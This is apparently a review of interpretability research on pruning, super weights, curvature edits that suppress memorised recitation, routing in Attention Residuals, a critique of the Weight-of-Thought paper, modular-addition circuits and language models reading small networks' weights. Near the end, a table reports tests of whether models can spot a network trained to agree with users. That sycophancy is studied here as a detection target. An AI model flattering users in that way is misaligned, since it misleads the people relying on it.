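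| Model | No pruning | Half removed by size | Half removed by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99% | 46.94% | 54.21% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.59% | 47.61% | 59.33% |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.38% | 53.83% | 63.60% |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97% | 62.74% | 66.67% |

In the smallest model, deleting weights by size lowers performance by 13 percentage points, and Wanda lowers it by about 6. In the largest, the drops are about 4 points and 0.3 points. Size becomes a better guide as the models grow, perhaps because a large model has more weights it doesn't need, but considering activations as well still helps a good deal.

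If we replace the model's error in Optimal Brain Damage with the squared change in one unit's total, the saliency of a weight is exactly the square of its Wanda score. The Wanda score therefore accounts for the size of a weight's input but not for what happens to the result afterwards. In the two-route example, the weight of 3 leading out of h1 scores zero because h1 is always zero. The weight of 4 leading into h1 scores well above zero, although the ReLU blocks its contribution.

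### Single weights that ruin a model

Yu and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. When they set one weight in an early MLP layer to zero, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, roughly what guessing would give. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. They then restored this "super weight" and removed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Accuracy fell only to 69.22%, and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

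The super weight's importance depends on its position in the network. Llama's MLP layers multiply two sets of values together and pass the result through a final matrix, the down projection. In one hidden unit, this multiplication produces an unusually large activation, which the super weight amplifies. This creates a huge value at one position in the residual stream that persists through the later layers. Removing the super weight shrinks this value by 75%. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

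That is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the huge activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight's other effects must account for the rest.

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" finds super weights by looking for large values in the input and output of the down projection while the model processes a prompt. The paper calls the method data-free because one prompt is enough, but the method reads activations as well as weights. The weights alone wouldn't be enough to identify a super weight, because we could rescale it too. If we divided all the down-projection weights from its hidden unit by 100 and multiplied the unit's activation by 100, the function would stay the same, but the most important weight in the model would be tiny.

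Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five, they zeroed one to six super weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and each model broke down. The perplexity of OLMo-1B, for instance, rose from 13.09 to 47,951. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these unharmed models, reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

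This is strong evidence that size alone does not identify super weights. It doesn't show that the five unharmed models have no super weights, because the researchers didn't search them for activation spikes. The search method and the set of models changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to adapt OLMo-1B to a set of science questions by training only the highest-ranked weights. Accuracy dropped from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison only once. Weights that are essential to a model may therefore be poor choices for further training.

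Results are mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs ("experts"). *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to the model's computation. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched on a small scale for single super weights in several such models. All of them had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he zeroed its candidates. Some activation spikes appeared only with the original demonstration prompt and disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts, so one prompt may not always be enough for such a search.

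Super weights don't fully explain large activations either. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes attempts to compress weight matrices by keeping only their largest components. Restoring the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the normal activations, and a layer without a super weight was just as sensitive to the compression.

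### Ranking by curvature, and what recitation uses

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, apply curvature to patterns spread across a whole matrix instead of to single weights. For each MLP matrix they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back (how the error would change with each output) on about 20 million tokens. They found the main directions of the activations and the main directions of the gradients. Every pair of one activation direction and one gradient direction defines a component of the matrix. Its estimated curvature is

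Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ × μⱼ

where λᵢ measures how strong gradient direction i is on average, and μⱼ does the same for activation direction j. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these add up to a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this ranking ignores how large each component is in the matrix.

Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, since a small change in the weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over many examples and found the reverse. Each memorised passage is sensitive to its own direction in the weights, so the average curvature along that direction is low, while directions that many inputs share keep a high average. Low average curvature therefore often marks a component that matters a lot on a few inputs, like the gate that opens only when x1 is above 0.95.

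An edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, kept 60% of the curvature in two matrices of each layer. Exact recitation of memorized passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for passages from the training data and from 99.9% to 16.1% for famous quotations. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so the edit damaged ordinary prediction as well.

Other abilities survived to very different degrees. As a share of the original model's accuracy, the edited model kept:

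- 95% to 106% on logical reasoning
- 93% to 99% on factual questions with the source text supplied
- 74% to 86% on factual questions answered from memory
- 66% to 74% on arithmetic and other mathematics

In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same collection barely changed. Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, also changed little, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model.

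The edit also impairs arithmetic, so it doesn't cleanly separate memory from reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

A method based only on the weights suppressed recitation nearly as well. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and orders them by size. Deleting the smallest components in another layer of the 7B model reduced recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. On the 1B model, it reduced recitation of quotations only to 39.6%, compared with 27.7% for the curvature method. In both cases the researchers used labelled examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, so component size alone didn't identify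 the right components to delete. The curvature ranking also separated memorised from ordinary text more consistently. In one layer, for example, the half of the activation directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text.

Some logical tasks improved after the edit. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* offers a possible reason, based on experiments with the Pythia language models, a two-layer transformer, and a simplified model of memory. Certain components, especially in MLP layers, store associations that generally hold across the training data. These can interfere with tasks where the answer depends on the given text, so removing them can help. A component may therefore have a substantial effect on the output and still make the model worse.

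### Routing mass and ablation cost

A 2026 transformer design called Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model mixes earlier states of the stream in proportions that add up to one. In Block Attention Residuals, a version that saves memory, most of these states are summaries of whole blocks of layers. The model computes the proportions anew for each input, so they aren't weights in the usual sense, but they seem to show directly where each layer gets its information.

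*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests whether a source's average proportion, or routing mass, predicts its causal effect. Javadov ran 200 prompts through a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each prompt lists names paired with values and ends with a request for the value of one name. To ablate a source, he set its proportion to zero and scaled up the others so that they still added up to one. He measured the effect as the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

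| Source | Mass, attention | Cost, attention | Mass, MLP | Cost, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In the MLP layers, the embedding has well under half the mass of the current block, but removing the embedding degrades performance about five times as much. In the attention layers, older blocks have the most mass, but removing the current block degrades performance more. The most recent completed block receives nearly a tenth of the mass in both kinds of layer, but removing it has almost no effect.

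Part of the mismatch probably comes from averaging. Javadov also ablated the sources separately in the early, middle and late thirds of the model, and all the damage from removing the embedding from the MLPs came from the early third. The mass figures average over all layers and describe only the last token of each prompt. Mass also leaves out how large each source's vector is and how the layer uses it. A layer-by-layer comparison that included vector sizes might agree better with the ablations.

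Javadov ran the same tests on an ordinary transformer loaded into the new design with fixed proportions. The current block had 84% of the mass, and removing it had an effect of 8.24, while removing any other source had an effect of at most 0.02. Mass and effect agree here, but the software set the proportions, so the agreement is little evidence about what the model learned. The main result comes from a single trained model that answered only 54% of these four-choice questions correctly. Removing a source might also have no effect because another source supplied the same information.

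### Where size does predict effect

Size is the best guide to a weight's importance when the weights being compared have inputs of similar scale and similar effects on later computation. It is also better for finding a large group of unimportant weights than for ranking individual ones. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could remove the smallest 30% to 50% of a pretrained transformer's weights, without retraining, before performance collapsed. The LLaMA-7B results show that removing half is too much for some models.

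Very large entries in attention matrices can be important as a group. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports how zeroing the outlying entries of LLaMA-3-8B's attention matrices affects its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the intact model scores 66%. Zeroing 234,239 entries in the key matrices lowered accuracy by 21.8 percentage points. Zeroing 883,337 entries in the query matrices lowered it by 17.2 points, so the average effect per entry was almost five times as large for keys. Zeroing the outliers in the value matrices lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. Even among outliers, a ranking by size needs to account for which matrix a weight belongs to.

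A single large value can also have a large effect if it is much larger than the values around it. LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, has one channel whose activation is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier at every position in the text. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing that channel reduces the model to repeating itself, whereas removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B, where no channel dominates, lowers accuracy only slightly on a small set of mathematics problems.

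Many small parts together can be as important as the large ones. In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where zeroing the outliers did the least damage, removing everything below the outlier threshold made the model collapse.

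## Weight-of-Thought: a system said to reason along routes found in its weights

Most of the work described so far uses weights to judge which parts of a network matter. In *Weight-of-Thought Reasoning*, Punjwani and Heck (2025) make the stronger claim that a network's weights contain "reasoning pathways", that a program can find these pathways before the network answers a question, and that the network reasons better when guided by them. One of their figures marks a chain of strong connections as the model's primary route for certain tasks. They published the paper at a workshop on language-model agents in Vienna in July 2025.

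Punjwani and Heck present the system as an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They want to use the structure inside the model instead of these written steps.

### How the system works

The system is a new network built on top of GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 turns the question into a vector, x₀. A component called the weight analyzer, written Ψ, reads some of the network's weights and produces guidance:

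P = Ψ(W)

The guidance has separate parts for the nodes, the connections between them, and the step that combines the nodes' results. The network then processes the question in five stages.

1. Eight nodes, each a small two-layer MLP, read the vector. The starting state of node i is σ(Wᵢx₀ ⊙ Pᵢ), where σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ normally means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.
2. The nodes exchange messages over several rounds. The score for a message between nodes i and j is (W_edge · [nᵢ, nⱼ] / √h) × Pᵢⱼ, where [nᵢ, nⱼ] is the two nodes' states joined end to end and √h is a scaling factor. A further function turns the scores into attention values, which set how much each message counts.
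3. The network adds up the final node states in proportions that sum to one.
4. Four refinement steps follow. Each one adds the output of a small MLP to the running vector, much as layers add to a residual stream.
5. An output head for the task turns the result into a category or a number.

For example, suppose a node's scores for messages from two other nodes are 2 and 1 before guidance. If the guidance values are 0.5 and 2, the scores become 1 and 2, so the second message now counts for more than the first.

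Punjwani and Heck also list a four-layer transformer among the system's parts, but it doesn't appear in their equations.

### What the weight analyzer reads

Punjwani and Heck's *Weight of Thought* doesn't define how Ψ computes the guidance. A diagram shows it taking the embedding weights, the nodes' weights and the weights that score messages as input. The last two sets belong to the new module, so they contain no routes that GPT-2 had already learned. The paper's example code creates a model from four numbers: the input size, the hidden layer size, the number of nodes and the number of reasoning steps. None of these specifies an existing network to analyze, although the software could load one internally.

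The equation for Ψ also limits the guidance, because it uses only the weights, which stay fixed after training. The guidance is therefore the same for every question. If a node's weights give the values 3 and 4, multiplying them by guidance of 2 and 0.5 gives 6 and 2. Doubling the first row of the node's weight matrix and halving the second would give the same result without any guidance.

Guidance for connections adds a little more, because it gives each pair of nodes its own multiplier, but an ordinary learned number for each pair could have the same effect. Ψ might still help during training, when the weights and the guidance change together. In their introduction, Punjwani and Heck also mention analyzing activations, which would let the guidance vary between questions, but their equation for Ψ contains only weights.

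### Results on reasoning problems

The system beat three baselines on all five kinds of problem. The baselines were a neural theorem prover, a model labelled "DQN Reasoner", and an unnamed language model of about 175 billion parameters (the size of GPT-3, from 2020) with chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives accuracy for the first two kinds of problem and mean squared error, where lower is better, for the other three.

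| Model | Syllogisms | Geometry | Number sequences | Algebra | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-of-Thought | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| DQN Reasoner | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.64 |

The system's errors are 28% to 34% lower than those of the next-best model. But its mean squared error is about 1, so a typical answer is off by about 1, unless the researchers rescaled the answers, which they don't mention doing. An error of that size makes the answer wrong on a problem like counting handshakes in a room.

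The advantage on syllogisms is three percentage points (0.91 against 0.88). It would take roughly 800 test questions to tell a gap that small from chance with reasonable confidence, and Punjwani and Heck don't give the size of their test sets. They trained the system on 80% of each dataset and tested it on another 10%. Chain-of-thought prompting usually involves no training on the task, so training on similar questions could explain some or all of the difference.

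The comparison of model sizes is also misleading. Punjwani and Heck report about 2 million parameters for their system, which can't include the GPT-2 encoder. The language-model baseline is almost 90,000 times larger than the new parts alone, and about 1,400 times larger than the system with the encoder included. That is still a big difference, but GPT-2 had already learned a lot about language before training of the new module began.

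### Removing parts of the system

Punjwani and Heck also removed or simplified parts of the system, because good scores alone don't show that routes in the weights are responsible for the results. These component ablations are the most relevant evidence in the paper.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.880 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| One refinement step | 0.792 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
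| No node specialization | 0.774 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| No message passing | 0.748 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| No weight direction | 0.678 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Linear chain only | 0.634 | 1.67 | 0.72 |

Removing the guidance from Ψ lowers performance by 23%, and forcing the nodes into a linear chain lowers it by 28%. However, the numbers are suspiciously regular: in every row, after rounding, the accuracy is 0.880 times the relative performance, and the error is 1.20 divided by the relative performance. Without the guidance from Ψ, for example, the relative performance is 0.77, the accuracy is 0.880 × 0.77 = 0.678, and the error is 1.20 ÷ 0.77 = 1.56.

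Separate measurements of accuracy and error would be very unlikely to match this closely in all five ablations. The simplest explanation is that some of the columns were calculated rather than measured separately. Punjwani and Heck call the relative performance "estimated" but don't explain how they estimated it. The full system's error of 1.20 is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the three errors average 0.92. Until someone repeats the ablations, the table is weak evidence for the size of any effect.

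Punjwani and Heck don't say whether they switched the guidance off in a trained system or retrained the system without it, so the 23% drop, even if real, is hard to interpret. Switching it off could lower performance just because the other weights had never been trained without it. If they retrained the system, the drop would show that the guidance helps, but perhaps only because it adds adjustable multipliers.

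### The figure with the boxed route

The claim about a primary route rests on a matrix in the paper's appendix. Each row is a node that sends information, each column is a node that receives it, and darker cells mark stronger connections. Dashed boxes highlight a chain from Input through Parse, Logic, Math and Verify to Output. Punjwani and Heck conclude that the system "identifies and reinforces pathways crucial for solving various problem types".

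The Weight-of-Thought paper doesn't define the numbers in the matrix. They could be guidance values, but guidance computed from weights alone would be the same for every task, so it couldn't reveal a route that the model uses only for some tasks. They could also be attention values, which change with the question. In that case, the figure would partly describe activations, and readers would need to know which questions produced it.

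The chain also fits poorly with the equations, which have no separate input and output nodes. Every node receives the question directly, and the network combines the final states of all eight, so information can pass from the question to the answer through any one node without any messages between nodes. A signal following the boxed chain would need at least three rounds of messages to get from Parse to Verify, and Punjwani and Heck don't report the number of rounds.

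A strong chain would be easy to find even in a random matrix. With eight nodes, there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ordered chains of four different nodes. If every connection had a random strength between 0 and 1, the average product of a chain's three links would be 0.125, but about ten of the 1,680 chains would, on average, have a product above 0.7. So someone who searches the finished matrix for a dark path will probably find one. A strong route may also have little effect for the reasons in the previous section, such as a signal that stops or is cancelled.

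Punjwani and Heck don't report removing the boxed chain or comparing it with a random one. Their closest test is a version with only a linear chain, which did worst of all. They don't specify the order of the nodes in that chain or whether it matches the boxed one. If anything, though, the result suggests that the system needs more than a single chain, which makes it harder to treat one route as its method.

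The matrix also differs from the weight matrices inside a pretrained language model. The node-to-node matrix of an eight-node network has at most 64 entries, and the network's designers built the nodes to exchange messages. A single MLP matrix in GPT-2 has about 2.4 million weights, and its rows and columns have no labels. Even a correct account of the eight nodes would therefore not explain how GPT-2 processes the question.

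### Where the names and explanations come from

The boxed chain looks like reasoning largely because of its labels. A path from Logic to Math suggests a method, but readers would learn little from a path from node 3 to node 6. As Olah argued about weights in general, a connection makes sense only to someone who understands what it connects.

Punjwani and Heck don't explain how they assigned the names. They report that different nodes become more active on different aspects of a task, but give no figures for any named node. They also plot the similarity between nodes at five points in training and find that the nodes become less alike. That is some evidence that the nodes specialize, but eight nodes could differ without one handling logic and another arithmetic. In another plot, they colour clusters of weights as logical, mathematical or contextual, again without explaining how they labelled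 each weight.

The paper also lists "reasoning processes" for sample questions. One question is whether all Bloops are Lazzies if all Bloops are Razzies and all Razzies are Lazzies, and its listed steps include "High activation in logical nodes" and "Direct inference path recognized". For a word problem about apples, the listed steps are to let x be the number of apples Mary has and 3x the number John has, then form the equation x + 3x = 40.

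But the output heads produce only categories and numbers, and nothing in the described architecture could write these sentences or equations. Someone may have written them after looking at activations, or they may illustrate how the system is supposed to work. Punjwani and Heck call a similar step-by-step trace in the appendix "illustrative". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanations are plausible, but there is no evidence that they are faithful.

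The explanations for the chain-of-thought baseline are odd too. In the apple problem, its fourth step correctly gives John 30 apples, but a fifth step, labelled as a miscalculation, gives 3 × 10 = 28. In the handshake problem, it reaches the correct answer of 45 and then changes it to 50. These examples might be real model outputs with labels added later, but they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

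### An experiment that could support the claim

Punjwani and Heck acknowledge part of the problem, writing that accuracy and mean squared error may not capture "causal validity", among other qualities, and that building their approach into very large existing models would be technically difficult. They also deserve credit for testing the effect of removing components at all, since many attractive diagrams of networks come with no such test.

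The system is small enough to test much more thoroughly. Its eight nodes have only 56 one-way links between them, so a researcher could remove each of the 1,680 four-node chains in turn. Before seeing any results, the researcher would have to publish the rule for Ψ and use it to choose a route for each task. The claim would have real support if removing the chosen route harmed its own task more than removing nearly any other chain did, and harmed other tasks less.

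A second test would remove everything except the chosen route, to see whether the route alone is enough to produce the answer. It would also have to block the direct connections from the question to later nodes and from earlier nodes to the answer, because information could otherwise bypass the route.

The node names need a separate test. Removing the Math node, for example, should increase errors more on number sequences than on syllogisms. To test the analyzer, someone could retrain the system with the guidance values shuffled between nodes or replaced with ordinary learned numbers. If these versions performed just as well, the benefit wouldn't come from routes that Ψ had found. Each version would need several training runs from different random starting weights, since a route that appears in only one run may be an accident.

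Punjwani and Heck report none of these tests, and no independent replication is known. A small trained module that adds useful processing to GPT-2's output could explain their results, whether or not the module reasons along the boxed route.

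## Small networks whose algorithm was read from their weights

Researchers have worked out the algorithms of a few small networks largely from their weights and then tested the explanations. Most of these researchers also needed activations, either to learn what the units meant or to follow the non-linear steps.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

In an early success, Cammarata and colleagues read the weights that feed InceptionV1's curve detectors (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). InceptionV1 applies each unit at every position in an image, so a connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier line and curve detectors whose angle fits the curve at that position, and negative weights from those whose angle conflicts with it. The grids for curves at different angles are roughly rotated copies of one another,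 so one rule describes many units.

The researchers had already shown the network photographs and drawn curves to learn what the units at both ends responded to. They then tested the rule by setting the weights of new curve detectors by hand and comparing these detectors with the trained ones. The hand-built units also detect curves, so the rule is enough to produce a curve detector. This doesn't show that every learned weight follows the rule, because the hand-built units leave out whatever the researchers didn't understand.

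### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. It is easy to define, but networks trained on it have surprisingly complex learning dynamics. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls it a canonical problem for this kind of research.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its MLP layer, and it was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest, and it got nearly all of them right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

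The network places each number on several circles and turns addition into rotation. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and the embedding supplies the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The final matrices then give each possible answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the circles. Every cosine is largest when c is correct.

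With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. On circle 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113 around the circle. That is nearly a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained network uses circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

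Much of this is visible in the weights, although not in any single weight. Nanda and colleagues rewrote each column of the embedding matrix as a sum of waves, using a Fourier transform. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. They also multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding to get the direct weight from each hidden unit to each logit. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles, reproduce this product with an error below 0.55% of its size.

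The embedding has six strong frequencies, but the rest of the network makes significant use of only five. Even in this very clean case, someone who chose frequencies only by their size in the embedding would have included one that hardly matters.

Identifying the middle of the algorithm, where the network multiplies sines and cosines, required activations as well as weights. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The predicted cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the sums that the final matrices compute from the hidden units. Justifying the focus on the product of the two final matrices also required running the network, because information can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, but removing this bypass left accuracy unchanged.

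Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten patterns from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

Assigning all 113 answers the same probability would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten patterns does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does not. The ten patterns are therefore sufficient and necessary.

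The account also helps explain grokking. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies at earlier stages of training, the loss began to fall well before the full network improved on new pairs. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. These results are good support for the algorithm because the earlier evidence for it came from the finished network, not from its training history.

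### Similar circles, possibly different algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token a fixed share. Both learned circular embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, and that the other used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

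The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes an absolute value, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply the two inputs. The two algorithms predict different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

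Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, but the sums are 0 and 2. The Pizza network needs several circles to handle such pairs. With only one circle, its accuracy on all pairs was 32.8%.

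When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. Under the Clock algorithm, the two responses should differ, so the 99% similarity is evidence against the Clock in the constant-attention network.

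The Pizza network's embedding also contained circles that barely affected its answers. The three main circles reached 99.7% accuracy by themselves, while three companion circles reached only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions formed early in training to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that the network later stopped using them. They remained visible in the weights, like the unused sixth frequency in the earlier network.

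Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They study the shape that all the neurons belonging to one representation form together, and compare these shapes across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that constant and learned attention produce equivalent representations and the same algorithm. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the same algorithm. The circles in the embedding couldn't settle the disagreement, since both networks have them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular structure as a regular finding across studies of modular addition.

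The task doesn't determine the number of circles either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight frequencies, while one-layer MLPs in other work used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers to add. A correct account of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another that performs the task equally well.

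### Layers that are easier to read

Another approach is to design the network so that its weights are easier to analyze. Llama's MLP layers pass one of their two sets of values through a non-linear function before multiplying them. Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave out that function. Each hidden unit then computes (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are its two lists of input weights, and an output is a weighted sum over the hidden units:

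y = Σₕ cₕ(wₕ · x)(vₕ · x) = xᵀQx

The matrix Q contains one number for every pair of inputs. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional table, or tensor, that describes the whole layer. A ReLU layer has no such table, because a unit's weights affect the output only when its total input is positive.

Q can then be split into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles that contribute separately to the output:

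y = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ · x)²

For example, suppose a hidden unit computes (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2). This equals x1² − x2², so the two inputs contribute separately even though the weights mix them. The eigenvectors are x1 alone, with an eigenvalue (λ) of 1, and x2 alone, with an eigenvalue of −1. Multiplying w by 100 and dividing v by 100 changes neither Q nor the eigenvectors, so this method avoids one of the scaling problems described earlier.

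Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of what a layer did in image classifiers. They used the eigenvectors to detect overfitting and tested them by intervention, building small changes to images from them that mislead the classifier. They also identified circuits in a small language model, but the features at the ends of those circuits came from the model's activations. The size of an eigenvalue doesn't measure its eigenvector's causal effect, because the eigenvector's contribution also depends on the input.

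Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, rely more completely on weights. They study small networks that compute logical formulas and look for patterns in the signs of the weights. They propose that inputs belonging to the same part of a formula share a code, a set of hidden units to which they all have positive weights.

Suppose a network has to decide whether "x1 and x2" or "x3 and x4" is true, with each input either 0 or 1:

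h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

The network outputs yes if the three activations add up to more than 1.5. Inputs x1 and x2 share the code {h1, h2}, while x3 and x4 share {h2, h3}. If both inputs in a pair are on, the total is at least 2. If only x1 and x3 are on, which doesn't satisfy the formula, the middle unit h2 still switches on, but the total is 1. h2 is confusing to look at because all four inputs feed it equally, but the codes show which inputs belong together even though h2 is part of both.

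Adler and colleagues used this kind of analysis to explain several small trained networks without examining activations, which makes theirs the strongest of these cases for reading weights alone. But they knew what the inputs meant and what sort of formula to look for, so they started with much more information than they would have for a language model.

### Language models as readers of weights

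In a 2026 report, Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did, how to repair them, and how to write new ones. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the core of the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made three to five attempts per network in most tests. In the reading tests below, neither model could run the network, although both could inspect attention patterns in the last test.

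| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts, 3 of 4 games |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts, 2 of 3 shapes |
| Name the language a text model learned from | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the heads that copy earlier text | Exact in all 3 models | Main head in 15 of 15 attempts, often with extra heads |
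| Pick the model trained to agree with users | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts, 3 of 3 pairs |

The game results aren't directly comparable because the networks had different inputs. Takehi and colleagues' networks took a simplified picture of the board, so their first-layer weights formed a kind of map. Kundu's networks took 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. For Breakout and Pong, Claude picked out the bytes with the largest first-layer weights and matched them to published memory maps it recalled, so the bytes' names didn't come from the weights. Kundu confirmed that these bytes had unusually large weights, but that doesn't establish their causal effect.

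Kundu used several controls for this sort of guessing. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. Reordering the hidden units made little difference, but this is a weak control because each row of weights still contains the same values. A more revealing test disguised four standard control tasks by adding unused inputs and outputs. The additions happened to give them the same dimensions as one of the tasks, a lunar-landing game, and Claude named that game in 26 of 28 attempts. With different dimensions, it named another known benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts, and all 21 answers were wrong. The other seven answers mentioned padding or unused inputs and were all correct.

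Claude was much better at finding structure inside text models. It multiplied attention matrices, and in every attempt the heads it chose scored higher on a later copying test than those it rejected. Researchers call these copying heads induction heads. But it answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name the training language, including for models trained on Python code and romanised Japanese.

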